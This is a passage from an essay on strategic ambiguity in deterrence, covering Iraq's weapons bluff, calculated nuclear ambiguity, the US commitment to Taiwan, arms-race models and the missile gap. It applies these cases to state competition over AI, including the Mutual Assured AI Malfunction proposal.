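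The small state loses from ambiguity because bolder opportunists attack it by mistake when it is armed. Disclosure would prevent those attacks, reducing its average loss by 0.96, but would invite attacks from more timid opportunists whenever the programme had failed, increasing its average loss by 0.40. The small state is therefore 0.56 worse off under ambiguity. Ambiguity is better for it than disclosure only if failure is fairly common. If investing succeeded with probability 0.6 and cost 0.72, the small state would lose 3.08 under disclosure and 3 under ambiguity. Both countries would then be better off with ambiguity, whoever led the big power, provided that *d* was more than two-thirds of *c*.

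### When inspectors do better

Sobel (1992), in *How (and When) to Communicate with Enemies*, had already argued that doubt can keep the peace between two countries whose arsenals are fixed. In his example, a country that attacks with more weapons than its enemy is certain to win, while a failed attack is a disaster. If neither knows how many weapons the other has, both may hesitate. If both can prove the size of their arsenals, the well-armed one does so to discourage attack, silence then looks like weakness, and both arsenals become known. One side then nearly always sees that it is stronger, and attacks. Before they know which of them will be stronger, both countries would be better off without the means of proof. A country that already knows it is strong may prefer to have them, since ambiguity prevents it from taking advantage of a weaker one.

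Baliga and Sjöström add the decision to arm, which Sobel leaves out. *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) also includes that decision, but reaches a conclusion much more favourable to inspections. It compares a game in which the big power can see whether the small state has armed with one in which it cannot. The big power may also offer a payment in return for verified disarmament. The paper finds that deterrence by doubt is best for both sides only under limited conditions, and that in most circumstances inspections are more likely to bring peace and prevent proliferation. The small state does not need ambiguity to extract payments either, because the big power is more willing to pay when it can verify disarmament. Benson and Wen think this may help explain why 190 countries had joined the NPT by 2012, while only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea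 remained outside.

Much of the disagreement between the models comes from their assumptions about what the big power wants. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an opportunist can gain from attacking a state because it is weak. In Benson and Wen's, attacking an unarmed state leaves the big power worse off, so a state can safely prove that it is weak. A state whose enemies want its territory therefore has reason to hide its weakness, but one whose enemies worry only about its weapons should invite them to inspect.

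Ambiguity can also cause the war it is meant to prevent. *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen, 2010) describes a big power that cannot see whether a small state has armed. Suppose the big power thinks there is an even chance that the small state badly wants nuclear weapons. It would lose 1 by leaving such a state armed, 0.4 by fighting any armed state, and 0.6 by buying the weapons back. If every state arms, it loses 0.5 on average by doing nothing, so it attacks. A small state with no other interest in nuclear weapons then arms too, because it expects the attack.

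A state may face one enemy who would attack it for being weak and another who would attack it for becoming strong. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) models this situation and shows that ambiguity can be an equilibrium, depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the accuracy of enemy intelligence matters. Suppose a state is equally likely to be weak or strong. One enemy attacks only if it is more than 70 percent sure that the state is weak, and the other only if it is more than 70 percent sure that the state is strong. With no other information, neither attacks, but proof of the state's condition would lead one of them to attack. If each enemy has a spy who is right 65 percent of the time, the spy's report can make it at most 65 percent sure, so neither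 attacks. If the spies are right 80 percent of the time, the enemy that would attack the state in its actual condition will usually get a correct report and attack.

### Iraq before 2003

Saddam Hussein's Iraq is the usual example of a weak state practising deterrence by doubt. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and tied economic sanctions to its cooperation with weapons inspectors. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on official records captured during the 2003 invasion, traces how Saddam responded.

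At first Saddam Hussein tried to resume the nuclear programme. Then he ordered the destruction of his forbidden weapons and of the evidence that they had existed. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil advised him to declare only what the inspectors already knew. Saddam and his advisers expected this to keep the inspection short. The concealment also made it harder for Iraq to prove that it had disarmed.

After Kamil defected in 1995, Iraq admitted more about its old programmes because it feared he had already revealed them. Saddam came to believe that cooperation would never end the sanctions, and in 1998 he stopped cooperating. The United Nations withdrew its inspectors that December, just before American and British air strikes, and Saddam refused to let them back. By then the Clinton administration had made it known that the sanctions would last as long as he was in power. He let inspectors return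 in 2002, when Iraq had no programme left to give up.

The evidence that Saddam was bluffing comes mainly from what Iraqi leaders said after their defeat. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006) drew on interviews with dozens of senior officials and on thousands of captured documents. It concluded that Saddam was trying to persuade one audience that the weapons were gone and another that Iraq still had them, which put him in "a diplomatic and propaganda Catch-22".

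Ali Hassan al-Majid, the general known as Chemical Ali, recalled Saddam telling senior colleagues at a meeting that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. According to the *Iraqi Perspectives Project*, someone suggested removing all doubt about this, and Saddam refused because a declaration might encourage Israel to attack. He kept up the doubt so well that months after the war, senior Iraqi officials thought weapons might still be hidden.

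Saddam gave a similar explanation in American custody but named a different enemy. He told an FBI interrogator in June 2004 that the threat from Iran was the main reason he had kept the inspectors out, according to The Irish Times' *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest*. He said he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react. The Herald's *FBI notes* reports that he also admitted to misjudging President George W. Bush, having expected only a limited attack that Iraq could absorb.

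These accounts need some caution. Saddam had an obvious interest in presenting his defiance as a defence of Iraq against Iran. The National Security Archive, which published the interviews, notes that the FBI expected Saddam to become dependent on his interrogator, George Piro, and that Piro was often openly sceptical of what Saddam told him.

*Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence in the captured records for a bluff aimed at Iran, Israel or domestic opponents. Iraqi officials feared that each admission about past weapons would anger the United States and embarrass Iraq's defenders in the Security Council. In a recording from August 1991, Saddam complained that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread". He also had reason to see some inspection demands as a threat to himself, since the inspectors wanted access to buildings his personal security apparatus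 used.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes Saddam as losing either way, because both further revelations and continued denial made an end to sanctions unlikely. He also had trouble controlling his officials, some of whom were afraid to disclose anything new, even with permission, in case it angered him.

For the early 1990s, fear of punishment is the better-supported explanation, because it rests on what Iraqi leaders told each other at the time. The bluff may have mattered more later, and Saddam could have had both reasons at once. Baliga and Sjöström used al-Majid's story as their example of deterrence by doubt before much of this research was done, and the example is less clear than it seemed in 2008. It is also hard to say whether the doubt deterred anyone, because Iran did not invade Iraq in those years but may not have wanted to.

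Doubt about Iraq's weapons did not deter the United States, which invaded in March 2003 with Britain and other allies. When Iraq did try to comply, American analysts intercepted orders to remove all traces of the old weapons programmes and took them for another deception, although the orders were genuine, according to Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD*. Iraq's long record of hiding weapons made it hard for the government to convince others that it no longer had any.

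Whether better proof would have saved Saddam depends on why the United States invaded. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into two schools. The security school holds that the Bush administration wanted to protect the country from Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists. If so, Washington resembled Benson and Wen's big power, and convincing inspections might have prevented the war. The hegemony school holds that the administration wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. In that case, proof of weakness would have done little to protect Saddam and might have made the invasion look easier.

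The security school's account also shows how fear of terrorism can defeat a strategy of doubt. In a version of the worked example, weapons in a crazy leader's hands would harm the big power three times as much as a fight with an armed state. Once the big power puts the chance of a crazy leader above one in eight, a normal state under ambiguity always invests, so the doubt no longer reduces arming. Saddam may have wanted Iran to think him dangerous, but an American leader worried about terrorists would have seen the same uncertainty as a reason to attack.

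### Does the argument carry over to AI?

The United States and China do not fit Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which one state is known to be armed and the other may have no weapons. Both countries have powerful AI, and each has to think of itself as a possible attacker as well as a possible target. Sobel's two countries are closer to them in this respect, but his example assumes that the better-armed side is sure to win. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither could count on winning a war merely because its AI was better.

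The model also assumes that a normal state wants weapons only in case of attack. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that ambiguity would break down if other benefits, such as prestige, were too important. AI has many peacetime uses, and in the worked example a modest peacetime benefit is enough to undermine the argument. If a successful investment also brings the small state a benefit worth more than about 0.59 whenever no attack comes, compared with the investment's cost of 0.96, the small state invests every time. The big power's doubt might still protect the small state, but it no longer discourages the small state from trying to arm. American and Chinese companies build AI because they expect to sell it, so uncertainty about their rivals' military strength is unlikely to make them stop.

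Doubt could do more to discourage Aldria from building a system that is useful only in war, such as one trained specifically to shut down Corvia's power grid. Aldria might skip that project if Corvia already suspected it of having such a system. Aldria would save less if the ability to attack networks came almost free with a general model that a company had built to sell, because most of the money would already have been spent.

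In the model, a state either has a weapon or does not, whereas Aldria's AI could be good at some attacks and poor at others. Baliga and Sjöström note that real weapons programmes also have several steps, and that a state that has completed only some of them may be open to a preemptive attack. They left that problem for later work, but Aldria, whose AI programme is unfinished, would face it too.

The nearest match to the model would be a small country that a great power suspects of having an AI weapon for attacking computer networks. The country might have no such weapon to show inspectors and hope that suspicion alone would keep the great power away. It would probably have to deal with both the United States and China. If one wanted to exploit its weakness and the other feared its strength, it would be in the position Hummel describes. How long its silence protected it would then depend on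 how good American and Chinese spies were.

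## Uncertain retaliation and threats against AI projects

Baliga and Sjöström studied doubt about whether a state is armed. No such doubt has existed about the United States since 1945. American officials instead practise calculated ambiguity by declining to say when they would use their nuclear weapons. *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan, 2000) quotes a typical statement from 1996, when Defence Secretary William Perry told a Senate committee that the government chose "not to specify in detail" how it would respond to a chemical attack. He added that the response would be devastating.

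### Why leave the response open?

A threat to answer a limited attack with nuclear war is hard to believe when the attacker could reply in kind. In a 1959 paper for RAND, an American research organisation, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed threatening a risk of disaster rather than disaster itself. Barash's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* recounts his picture of two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since he would die too. But one can move closer to the edge, where he might slip and drag the other down, and the more frightened climber will give way. War Room, a US Army War College journal, applies Schelling's idea to the defence of Taiwan.

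Calculated ambiguity differs from this because a president who won't say what he would do still decides for himself, whereas the climber cannot control whether he slips. An adversary can therefore try to predict the president's choice from his interests and record.

Sagan argues that deterrence depends on the expected damage from retaliation, not on uncertainty itself. An attacker holds back if the damage, multiplied by the chance of retaliation, exceeds his expected gain. If he expects to gain 10 and nuclear retaliation would do 1,000 in damage, a chance of just over 1 percent deters him. If the worst response would do only 50 in damage, the chance has to be above 20 percent. A state with a terrible enough weapon can therefore leave its response open, but one with weaker means has to convince its rivals that it will probably use them.

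### The warning to Iraq

In January 1991, the United States and its allies were preparing to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and feared that Saddam Hussein would use chemical or biological weapons against their troops. In a letter to Saddam, which the White House released in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter* (1991), President George H. W. Bush wrote that he wanted to "eliminate any uncertainty or ambiguity" about what the United States was prepared to do. He named three things it would not tolerate: the use of chemical or biological weapons, the destruction of Kuwait's oil installations, and terrorism against members of the coalition. He left the punishment vague, saying only that Iraq would pay "a terrible price".

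On 9 January 1991, Bush told reporters that Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, had refused to carry the letter (*The President's News Conference on the Persian Gulf Crisis*, 1991). But Aziz had just spent nearly seven hours with Secretary of State James Baker, who gave him a similar warning in person.

Bush had already decided at a meeting in December not to retaliate with nuclear weapons, even for a chemical or biological attack. Baker, who coined the term "calculated ambiguity", recalled in his memoirs that he "deliberately left the impression" that such an attack could bring a nuclear response. His explicit threat was to remove the Iraqi regime.

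Iraq never used its chemical or biological weapons in the war, and many American officials concluded that the hints had worked. Wafic al-Samarrai, who had headed Iraqi military intelligence, later said that Saddam was convinced the Americans would use nuclear weapons. Sagan is suspicious of such testimony because it made Iraq look like a victim and sounded better at home than admitting that the leaders feared for themselves. Iraqi forces also set fire to the Kuwaiti oil fields and Saddam ordered terrorist attacks, two of the three things Bush had forbidden. Sagan calls the evidence inconclusive.

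A recording from before the war makes the effect of the hints still harder to judge. Iddon reports in *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War* that a month before invading Kuwait, Saddam told his advisers that the Americans or the British would use atomic weapons against him if the fighting went badly. So he invaded even though he already expected what Baker later tried to suggest. He also said that he would have to use his own chemical and biological weapons. Fear of a nuclear attack may have kept him from using them once the war began, but on this evidence it could also have led him to use them.

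### The commitment trap

Sagan's main objection to calculated ambiguity is that a president who has hinted at nuclear retaliation, and is then attacked, may feel he has to follow through to protect his own reputation and the country's. Adversaries take the hint seriously only because they expect him to feel this way. Sagan calls this the "commitment trap", in which a threat that makes an attack less likely also makes nuclear use more likely if the attack comes anyway.

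An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that without a hint, there is a 20 percent chance of a chemical attack and a 1 percent chance that the president would answer one with nuclear weapons. If a hint halves the chance of an attack but raises the chance of a nuclear answer to 20 percent, the overall chance of nuclear use rises tenfold, from 0.2 percent to 2 percent. The hint would have to cut the chance of a chemical attack to 1 percent to keep the chance of nuclear use from rising.

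Sagan's best evidence is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned, in fairly vague terms, against placing offensive missiles in Cuba. A month later he learned that the Soviet Union had placed them there, and told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." He thought his warning had forced him to respond.

Ambiguity is also difficult for a large government to maintain. In 1996 a Pentagon official named a particular nuclear bomb as the best weapon against a suspected chemical plant in Libya, and the reaction was so bad that the Pentagon publicly denied considering it. Two years later the general in charge of US strategic forces told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" if rogue states used weapons of mass destruction. The memoirs of Bush and Baker also showed adversaries that the hints of 1991 were a bluff, so a later president may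 have to be more explicit to be believed.

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais replied that there can be no trap if the president has not promised a nuclear response, and that calculated ambiguity is meant to avoid such a promise. He could not believe that a president would make such a grave decision for the sake of reputation. *Some Thoughts on No First Use* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009) quotes his reply but sides with Sagan, noting that Tertrais himself relies on reputation when he warns that allies would lose faith in American protection if the United States promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

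Neither side can settle this from history, because no country has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Bush's private decision suggests that a president can hint without feeling bound, but Iraq never tested him. Kennedy felt bound to act, but he chose a naval blockade even though his staff had drafted a speech announcing an air attack. Sagan himself calls the trap a matter of degree and doubts that any president would answer a very small chemical attack with nuclear weapons.

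### An ambiguous promise to Taiwan

The United States does not say whether it would fight if China attacked Taiwan. RAND's *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) calls the intended result "dual deterrence". China is meant to hold back because the United States might intervene, and Taiwan is meant to avoid provoking China because it cannot count on American help.

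A firm US promise to defend Taiwan would create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the consequences. Taiwan might, for example, spend less on its own defence. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* presents a formal model in which an ambiguous promise deters better than either neutrality or a guarantee. The ambiguity deters China as if the United States were certain to defend Taiwan, but Taiwan still prepares to defend itself without US help.

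The result depends on a special meaning of ambiguity, named after the economist Daniel Ellsberg. Suppose China attacks if it puts the chance of American intervention below 40 percent, and Taiwan pays for a strong defence only if it puts that chance below 30 percent. If both know the chance, the United States cannot both deter China and get Taiwan to arm itself, because any chance high enough to deter China is too high for Taiwan to pay for a strong defence. Now suppose both know only that the chance is between 20 and 70 percent. Ellsberg observed that people dislike odds they cannot know, and models of this behaviour often assume they plan for the odds that would be worst for them. China then plans for 70 percent and does not attack, and Taiwan plans for 20 percent and arms itself.

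Both governments therefore have to be pessimistic, and the range has to stay wide, though a leaked war plan or a careless remark by a president could narrow it. The model also requires the United States to be clearly stronger than China. When the two are near equals, China can offer Taiwan a guarantee of its own, and the United States can keep Taiwan from changing sides only by making a firm commitment, which weakens deterrence somewhat. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* argues that the United States is about to abandon ambiguity for this reason.

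Taiwan's behavior does not fit the model well. War on the Rocks' *The Counter Intuitive Sensbility of Taiwan’s New Defense Strategy* (2021) argues that American ambiguity led Taiwan to adopt a strategy designed to make US intervention as likely as possible, even though its forces would not last as long against a Chinese attack. As the model assumes, Taiwan feared that the US might not intervene, but it tried to draw the US in instead of preparing to fight alone.

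Replacing ambiguity with a clear promise would be complicated too. The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* says the United States would have to define which events would trigger its help, including a blockade, and set conditions that discourage Taiwan from acting recklessly. Benson argues that an ambiguous commitment can also restrain an ally by leaving it with more of the risk, but most alliances have set conditions instead. His *Constructing International Security* counts 259 alliances that states formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter attacks on allies. Only 46 of them made ambiguous commitments, and another 139 promised help only if an outsider started the fighting.

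### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has worked with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, on a theory of deterrence for AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which an attack by either side would bring about its own ruin. Their argument has five steps:

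1. A state that tries to dominate the world through AI will either lose control of its system or keep it.
2. If it loses control, the system endangers everyone. If it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy.
3. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds.
4. They can probably do so, because a very large AI project is hard to hide and hard to protect.
5. Knowing this, no state tries.

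Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already describes relations between the AI superpowers. Unlike a nuclear strike made in revenge, disabling an unfinished project would remove the danger, so the threat is easier to believe. Mei and Liu point out in *Deterrence Through Ambiguity* that a defender may be unable to convince others that it will retaliate against future aggression. A state that feared a rival's AI project would have less trouble convincing others that it would act, because waiting would only make the rival stronger. But the rival might retaliate, and it might have nuclear weapons.

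The threat is more explicit than Bush's warning to Iraq. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree on an escalation ladder, an ordered list of hostile steps from espionage to open attack, so that nobody mistakes a lesser step for the start of a war. They also want each side's readiness to act to be common knowledge, meaning that both know it and know that the other knows it. They do not specify when a project becomes intolerable. They write that a state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk".

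So MAIM leaves some doubt about the response. It could probably work with much more, but it could not work with much doubt about the rival's progress, as a calculation for Aldria and Corvia shows. *Against racing to AGI* sets out the case for racing with illustrative payoffs, in which a state gets 4 if it races alone and 3 if neither side races. Suppose that Corvia is not racing, and that Aldria gets 0 if Corvia disables Aldria's AI project, whether or not the project was a bid for dominance.

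If Corvia's intelligence raises the alarm over 90 percent of real bids and 10 percent of harmless projects, Aldria is better off not racing as long as Corvia would act on more than about 30 percent of alarms. If the figures are 60 and 40 percent, Corvia has to act on more than about 83 percent of alarms. If the alarm is equally likely either way, no threat can deter Aldria, because it would run the same risk of losing its project whether it raced or not.

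Hendrycks and his co-authors ask for transparency into data centres so that states can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers. They expect the threat of attack to give states leverage to demand inspections, so that states need not rely on spies alone. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. They think AI systems might one day inspect sites and report only whether they comply, although they call this speculative.

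| | Iraq, 1991 | Taiwan | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | Chemical or biological attack, oil fires, terrorism | A Chinese attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| Can the threatening state see it happen? | Usually | Yes | Only with good intelligence or inspections |
| What stays uncertain | The punishment | Whether the United States would fight | When a rival would act, and how far it would go |

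The main published criticism of the policy is that governments can both overestimate and underestimate a rival's progress, as AI Frontiers argues in its article on the "observability problem". A missed project would defeat the policy, and a false alarm could start the conflict that the policy is meant to prevent.

Critics also doubt that states would behave as the theory predicts. *Demonstrating Restraint* says that Hendrycks and his co-authors are at the high end of opinion on the likelihood of preventive conflict, and that other analysts think it much less likely. It also objects that a later article by Hendrycks and another co-author claims states cannot trust rivals with superintelligence, but does not consider whether a state might deliberately earn that trust. *Against racing to AGI* counts preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race, although it accepts that carefully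 designed deterrence might help.

Sagan's commitment trap may also apply here. A government that has made its readiness to disable a rival's project common knowledge would find it harder to ignore an alarm, even one it suspected was false. Calculated ambiguity would make it easier to wait and check, though the rival might be less afraid.

### When being close invites attack

States have often had to decide whether to attack a rival's unfinished nuclear programme. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model one state that invests in such a programme while another monitors it imperfectly. If they cannot reach a deal, the monitoring state waits until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Chance determines when the programme makes progress and when the monitoring state finds out. That state may learn only after the bomb is finished, or it may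 attack by mistake because it overestimates the programme's progress. Bas and Coe find that the progress of real nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain how most such confrontations went.

They also find that better monitoring may encourage states to seek nuclear weapons. This could happen because a rival with good information can wait, rather than having to attack early for fear of missing the last step, which makes starting a programme less dangerous. Inspections of data centres could also encourage AI projects, by letting each state build up to just short of the point at which its rival would act.

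The watcher in this model can wait because it has some idea of how close the programme is to a bomb. A government watching an AI project may not get such a warning. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help, and calculate that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. A government that expected this would have to act earlier, on weaker evidence, and so would be more likely to attack by mistake.

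Letting a rival see its progress can make a state more or less safe, depending partly on what the rival already suspects. Suppose Corvia attacks whenever it thinks Aldria will probably finish a dangerous system within a year. If Corvia cannot see Aldria's project and puts the chance at 30 percent, it waits, even if the system is nearly ready. If it puts the chance at 70 percent, it attacks, even if Aldria is years away. Showing Corvia the project would lead to an attack in the first case and could prevent one in the second. Aldria cannot simply hide the project when that suits it, because Corvia may take a refusal to show it as a sign that the system is nearly finished.

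Israel in 1967 was close to the first case, since Egypt knew enough about Dimona to consider bombing it. Iraq in 2003 resembled the second. But a visible programme is not always attacked. According to Hendrycks et al., the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

### Fear of a decisive advantage

A state may also provoke an attack if others expect AI to give it overwhelming power, even if AI never does. *Demonstrating Restraint*, published in February 2026, examines how other governments might react if they thought the United States was about to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way on everything, indefinitely. They would most fear that the United States would use it to threaten their countries' survival, which the paper calls "trampling". They might then take preventive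 action even at some risk of nuclear war, or develop their own AI more recklessly to keep up. The paper argues that such an advantage is probably impossible, since it would require the United States to be nearly safe from retaliation, but fear of it could still cause a war.

A rival's doubts could help to prevent a war. The rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to trample others. If Beijing gave each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would see a 12.5 percent chance of being trampled. If Washington could lower the last figure to 20 percent, the total would fall to 5 percent. The United States would only need to keep the perceived risk below the level at which China would go to war, even if Beijing still saw some danger. The paper adds that a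 rival expecting to catch up would need reassurance only until it did.

A U.S. promise of restraint would still be hard to believe. The paper describes a "power shift" problem, in which the United States might find a promise worth keeping today but not after AI had made the country far stronger. A "type shift" problem also arises because a new president, or the same one with much more power, might have different aims. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it.

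Official silence would not stop rivals from forming a view of American AI capabilities, because they watch American companies as well as the government. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research finding that Chinese military analysts treated DeepMind's success with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

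## Worst-case assumptions and the security dilemma

Rivals will form a view of a state's AI whether or not its government talks about it, and according to the inflammation claim that view will be pessimistic. The reasoning is older than AI. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), the political scientist John Herz described groups that have no common government and gather power to protect themselves from attack. Their power makes their neighbours less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst", so the neighbours gather power as well, even if nobody wants a war.

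Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why some states escape the dilemma more easily than others. He started from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs after a rabbit, the rest go hungry. They all prefer stag to rabbit, so a hunter leaves his post only because he suspects that someone else will.

### What the argument needs

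The argument starts with a state that cannot see how strong its rival is. Official silence creates this uncertainty only if the other evidence leaves a dangerous capability possible. If Corvia knows that Aldria lacks the electricity for a large data centre, it has little reason to worry about what Aldria isn't saying.

Worst-case assumptions make sense only if underestimating a rival is much more dangerous than overestimating it. Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma, and this fear varies a good deal between states. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would already have been in grave danger by then, so it had to watch every conflict closely. Americans later disagreed about how dangerous it would be to fall behind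 the Soviet Union on the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

Governments also have to plan for the worst, and they can do so without noticing. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared the outcomes if Britain built a railway, if Russia built one, and if both did, and it favoured building, but it did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

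Finally, the rival has to see the build-up and take it as a threat. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. But Germans knew that the British navy could seize their colonies and trade. Jervis argues that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. AI poorly meets the second condition because its military and civilian uses are often functionally identical, as Vaynman and Volpe note in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

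By this stage the doubt is about intentions. Britain could count German battleships but could not tell from the count what Germany meant to do with them. Verified facts can stop the spiral only if they address what the rival fears, arrive while it can still change course, and are reassuring.

### How a small doubt can spread

Two states that both prefer peace, and both know it, should be able to stay unarmed. Jervis thought that spirals happened partly because leaders did not understand them. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that fully rational leaders can also end up in a spiral if each thinks there is a small chance that the other wants weapons regardless of what its rival does.

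In their model, two leaders decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Each knows his own cost of building, and the other knows only the range it comes from. The cost includes political and moral reluctance, less any private benefit such as prestige, so a leader with a low cost is one who is keen to build. Suppose the costs range evenly from 0 to 8, that being unarmed beside an armed rival costs 10, and that being the only one armed is worth 0.4. Aldria's payoffs are then:

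| | Corvia builds | Corvia does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Aldria builds | minus its cost | 0.4 minus its cost |
| Aldria does not build | −10 | 0 |

A leader whose cost is below 0.4 builds whatever the other does. Only 5 percent of leaders are like this, and all the others would most prefer that nobody built. But a 5 percent chance of facing an armed rival and losing 10 is enough to make every leader with a cost up to 0.88 build as well. This raises the chance of facing an armed rival to 11 percent, so leaders with somewhat higher costs also build. The share that builds rises to 18 percent, then 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82, until it includes everyone. In the only equilibrium, both sides always build, although there is a 90 percent chance that both leaders would have preferred that neither did.

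This happens whenever the distribution of costs meets what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. The condition requires that, for every cost *c* in the range, the chance that the rival's cost is no higher than *c*, multiplied by the loss from being caught unarmed, is at least *c*. In the example the chance is *c*/8 and the loss is 10, so the condition always holds. It fails if keen leaders are rare enough that the moderately reluctant can ignore them.

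How far building spreads also depends on how much a state loses by being caught unarmed. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) gives a formula for the case in which some leaders find building so costly that they would never do it. If the loss in the example is 7 instead of 10, the spread stops when 29 percent of leaders build. A modest reduction in the loss from being exploited therefore makes a large difference, as Jervis thought.

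In this model, each leader knows that the other is able to build, but not how much he wants to. Baliga and Sjöström note that the fear cannot spread if everyone knows one leader's preferences. Laboratory inspections cannot establish those preferences.

Inspectors could still help by giving each side time. Suppose Corvia can see whether Aldria has started to build and still has time to build in reply. Aldria's leader knows that if he builds, Corvia will too, so he gains no advantage. If he holds back, only a Corvian leader from the keenest 5 percent will exploit him. He therefore builds only if his cost is below 0.5, and the chance that neither side builds rises from zero to about 89 percent. Jervis likewise says that a state able to survive being cheated can wait and see what the other does. Inspection would not help in this way if the first state to build gained a lead that nobody could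 close.

Non-binding talk can sometimes prevent the race as well. Suppose each leader announces that he is a dove or a hawk before deciding whether to arm. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which leaders who are moderately keen to arm say "hawk", even though every leader wants the other to stay unarmed, because they most want to know what the other will do and match it. If both say "hawk", neither arms, since each has shown that he isn't among the keenest. If only one says it, both arm. If both say "dove", reluctant leaders don't arm, but the keenest, who were lying, do.

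In the example, the chance that neither side builds is then about 44 percent. If being the only one armed were worth just 0.04, so that one leader in 200 always wanted to build, that chance would be about 73 percent. Without talk, both sides would certainly build in either case.

Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of all three kinds of leader in their model. Germany responded hawkishly when Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913. Hitler was a false dove in 1935, when he signed an agreement limiting his fleet to 35 percent of Britain's without intending to keep it. The American and Soviet leaders who agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963 may both have been sincere. These examples were chosen to fit the three categories, so they do not test the model, but the German ones show why a worried state would want evidence beyond a rival's assurances.

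### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The United States could not tell how many such missiles would follow. American spy planes had photographed only parts of Soviet territory, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

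Lacking firm evidence of the size of the Soviet missile force, American intelligence agencies estimated what Soviet industry could achieve if it tried. An estimate of August 1958 put the possible Soviet force at 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Two years later the agencies had lowered their forecasts for mid-1961 but disagreed about the number. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles built in response, expected about 200 Soviet missiles, the Central Intelligence Agency about 150, and the Army and Navy about 50. John F. Kennedy made the supposed Soviet lead, the "missile gap", a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

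Satellite photographs then led the agencies to cut their estimate in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had about 4, while the United States had about 40 intercontinental missiles on land and others on submarines, so the gap was in America's favour.

The United States deployed most of its missile force after this point, which suggests that ignorance was not driving the build-up. The Minuteman, which made up most of the land-based force, entered service only in late 1962. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles on land and at sea.

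Robert McNamara, who was defence secretary throughout, defended the decision in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He said that in 1961 the Soviet Union had few missiles but could have built many more, and that a planner "must prepare for the worst plausible case". He said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. Satellites had ended American doubt about the existing Soviet force, but they could not show what Moscow might decide to build in the next five years. Uncertainty therefore still contributed to the build-up after 1961, although McNamara had an interest in saying so because it made an excessive arsenal look prudent.

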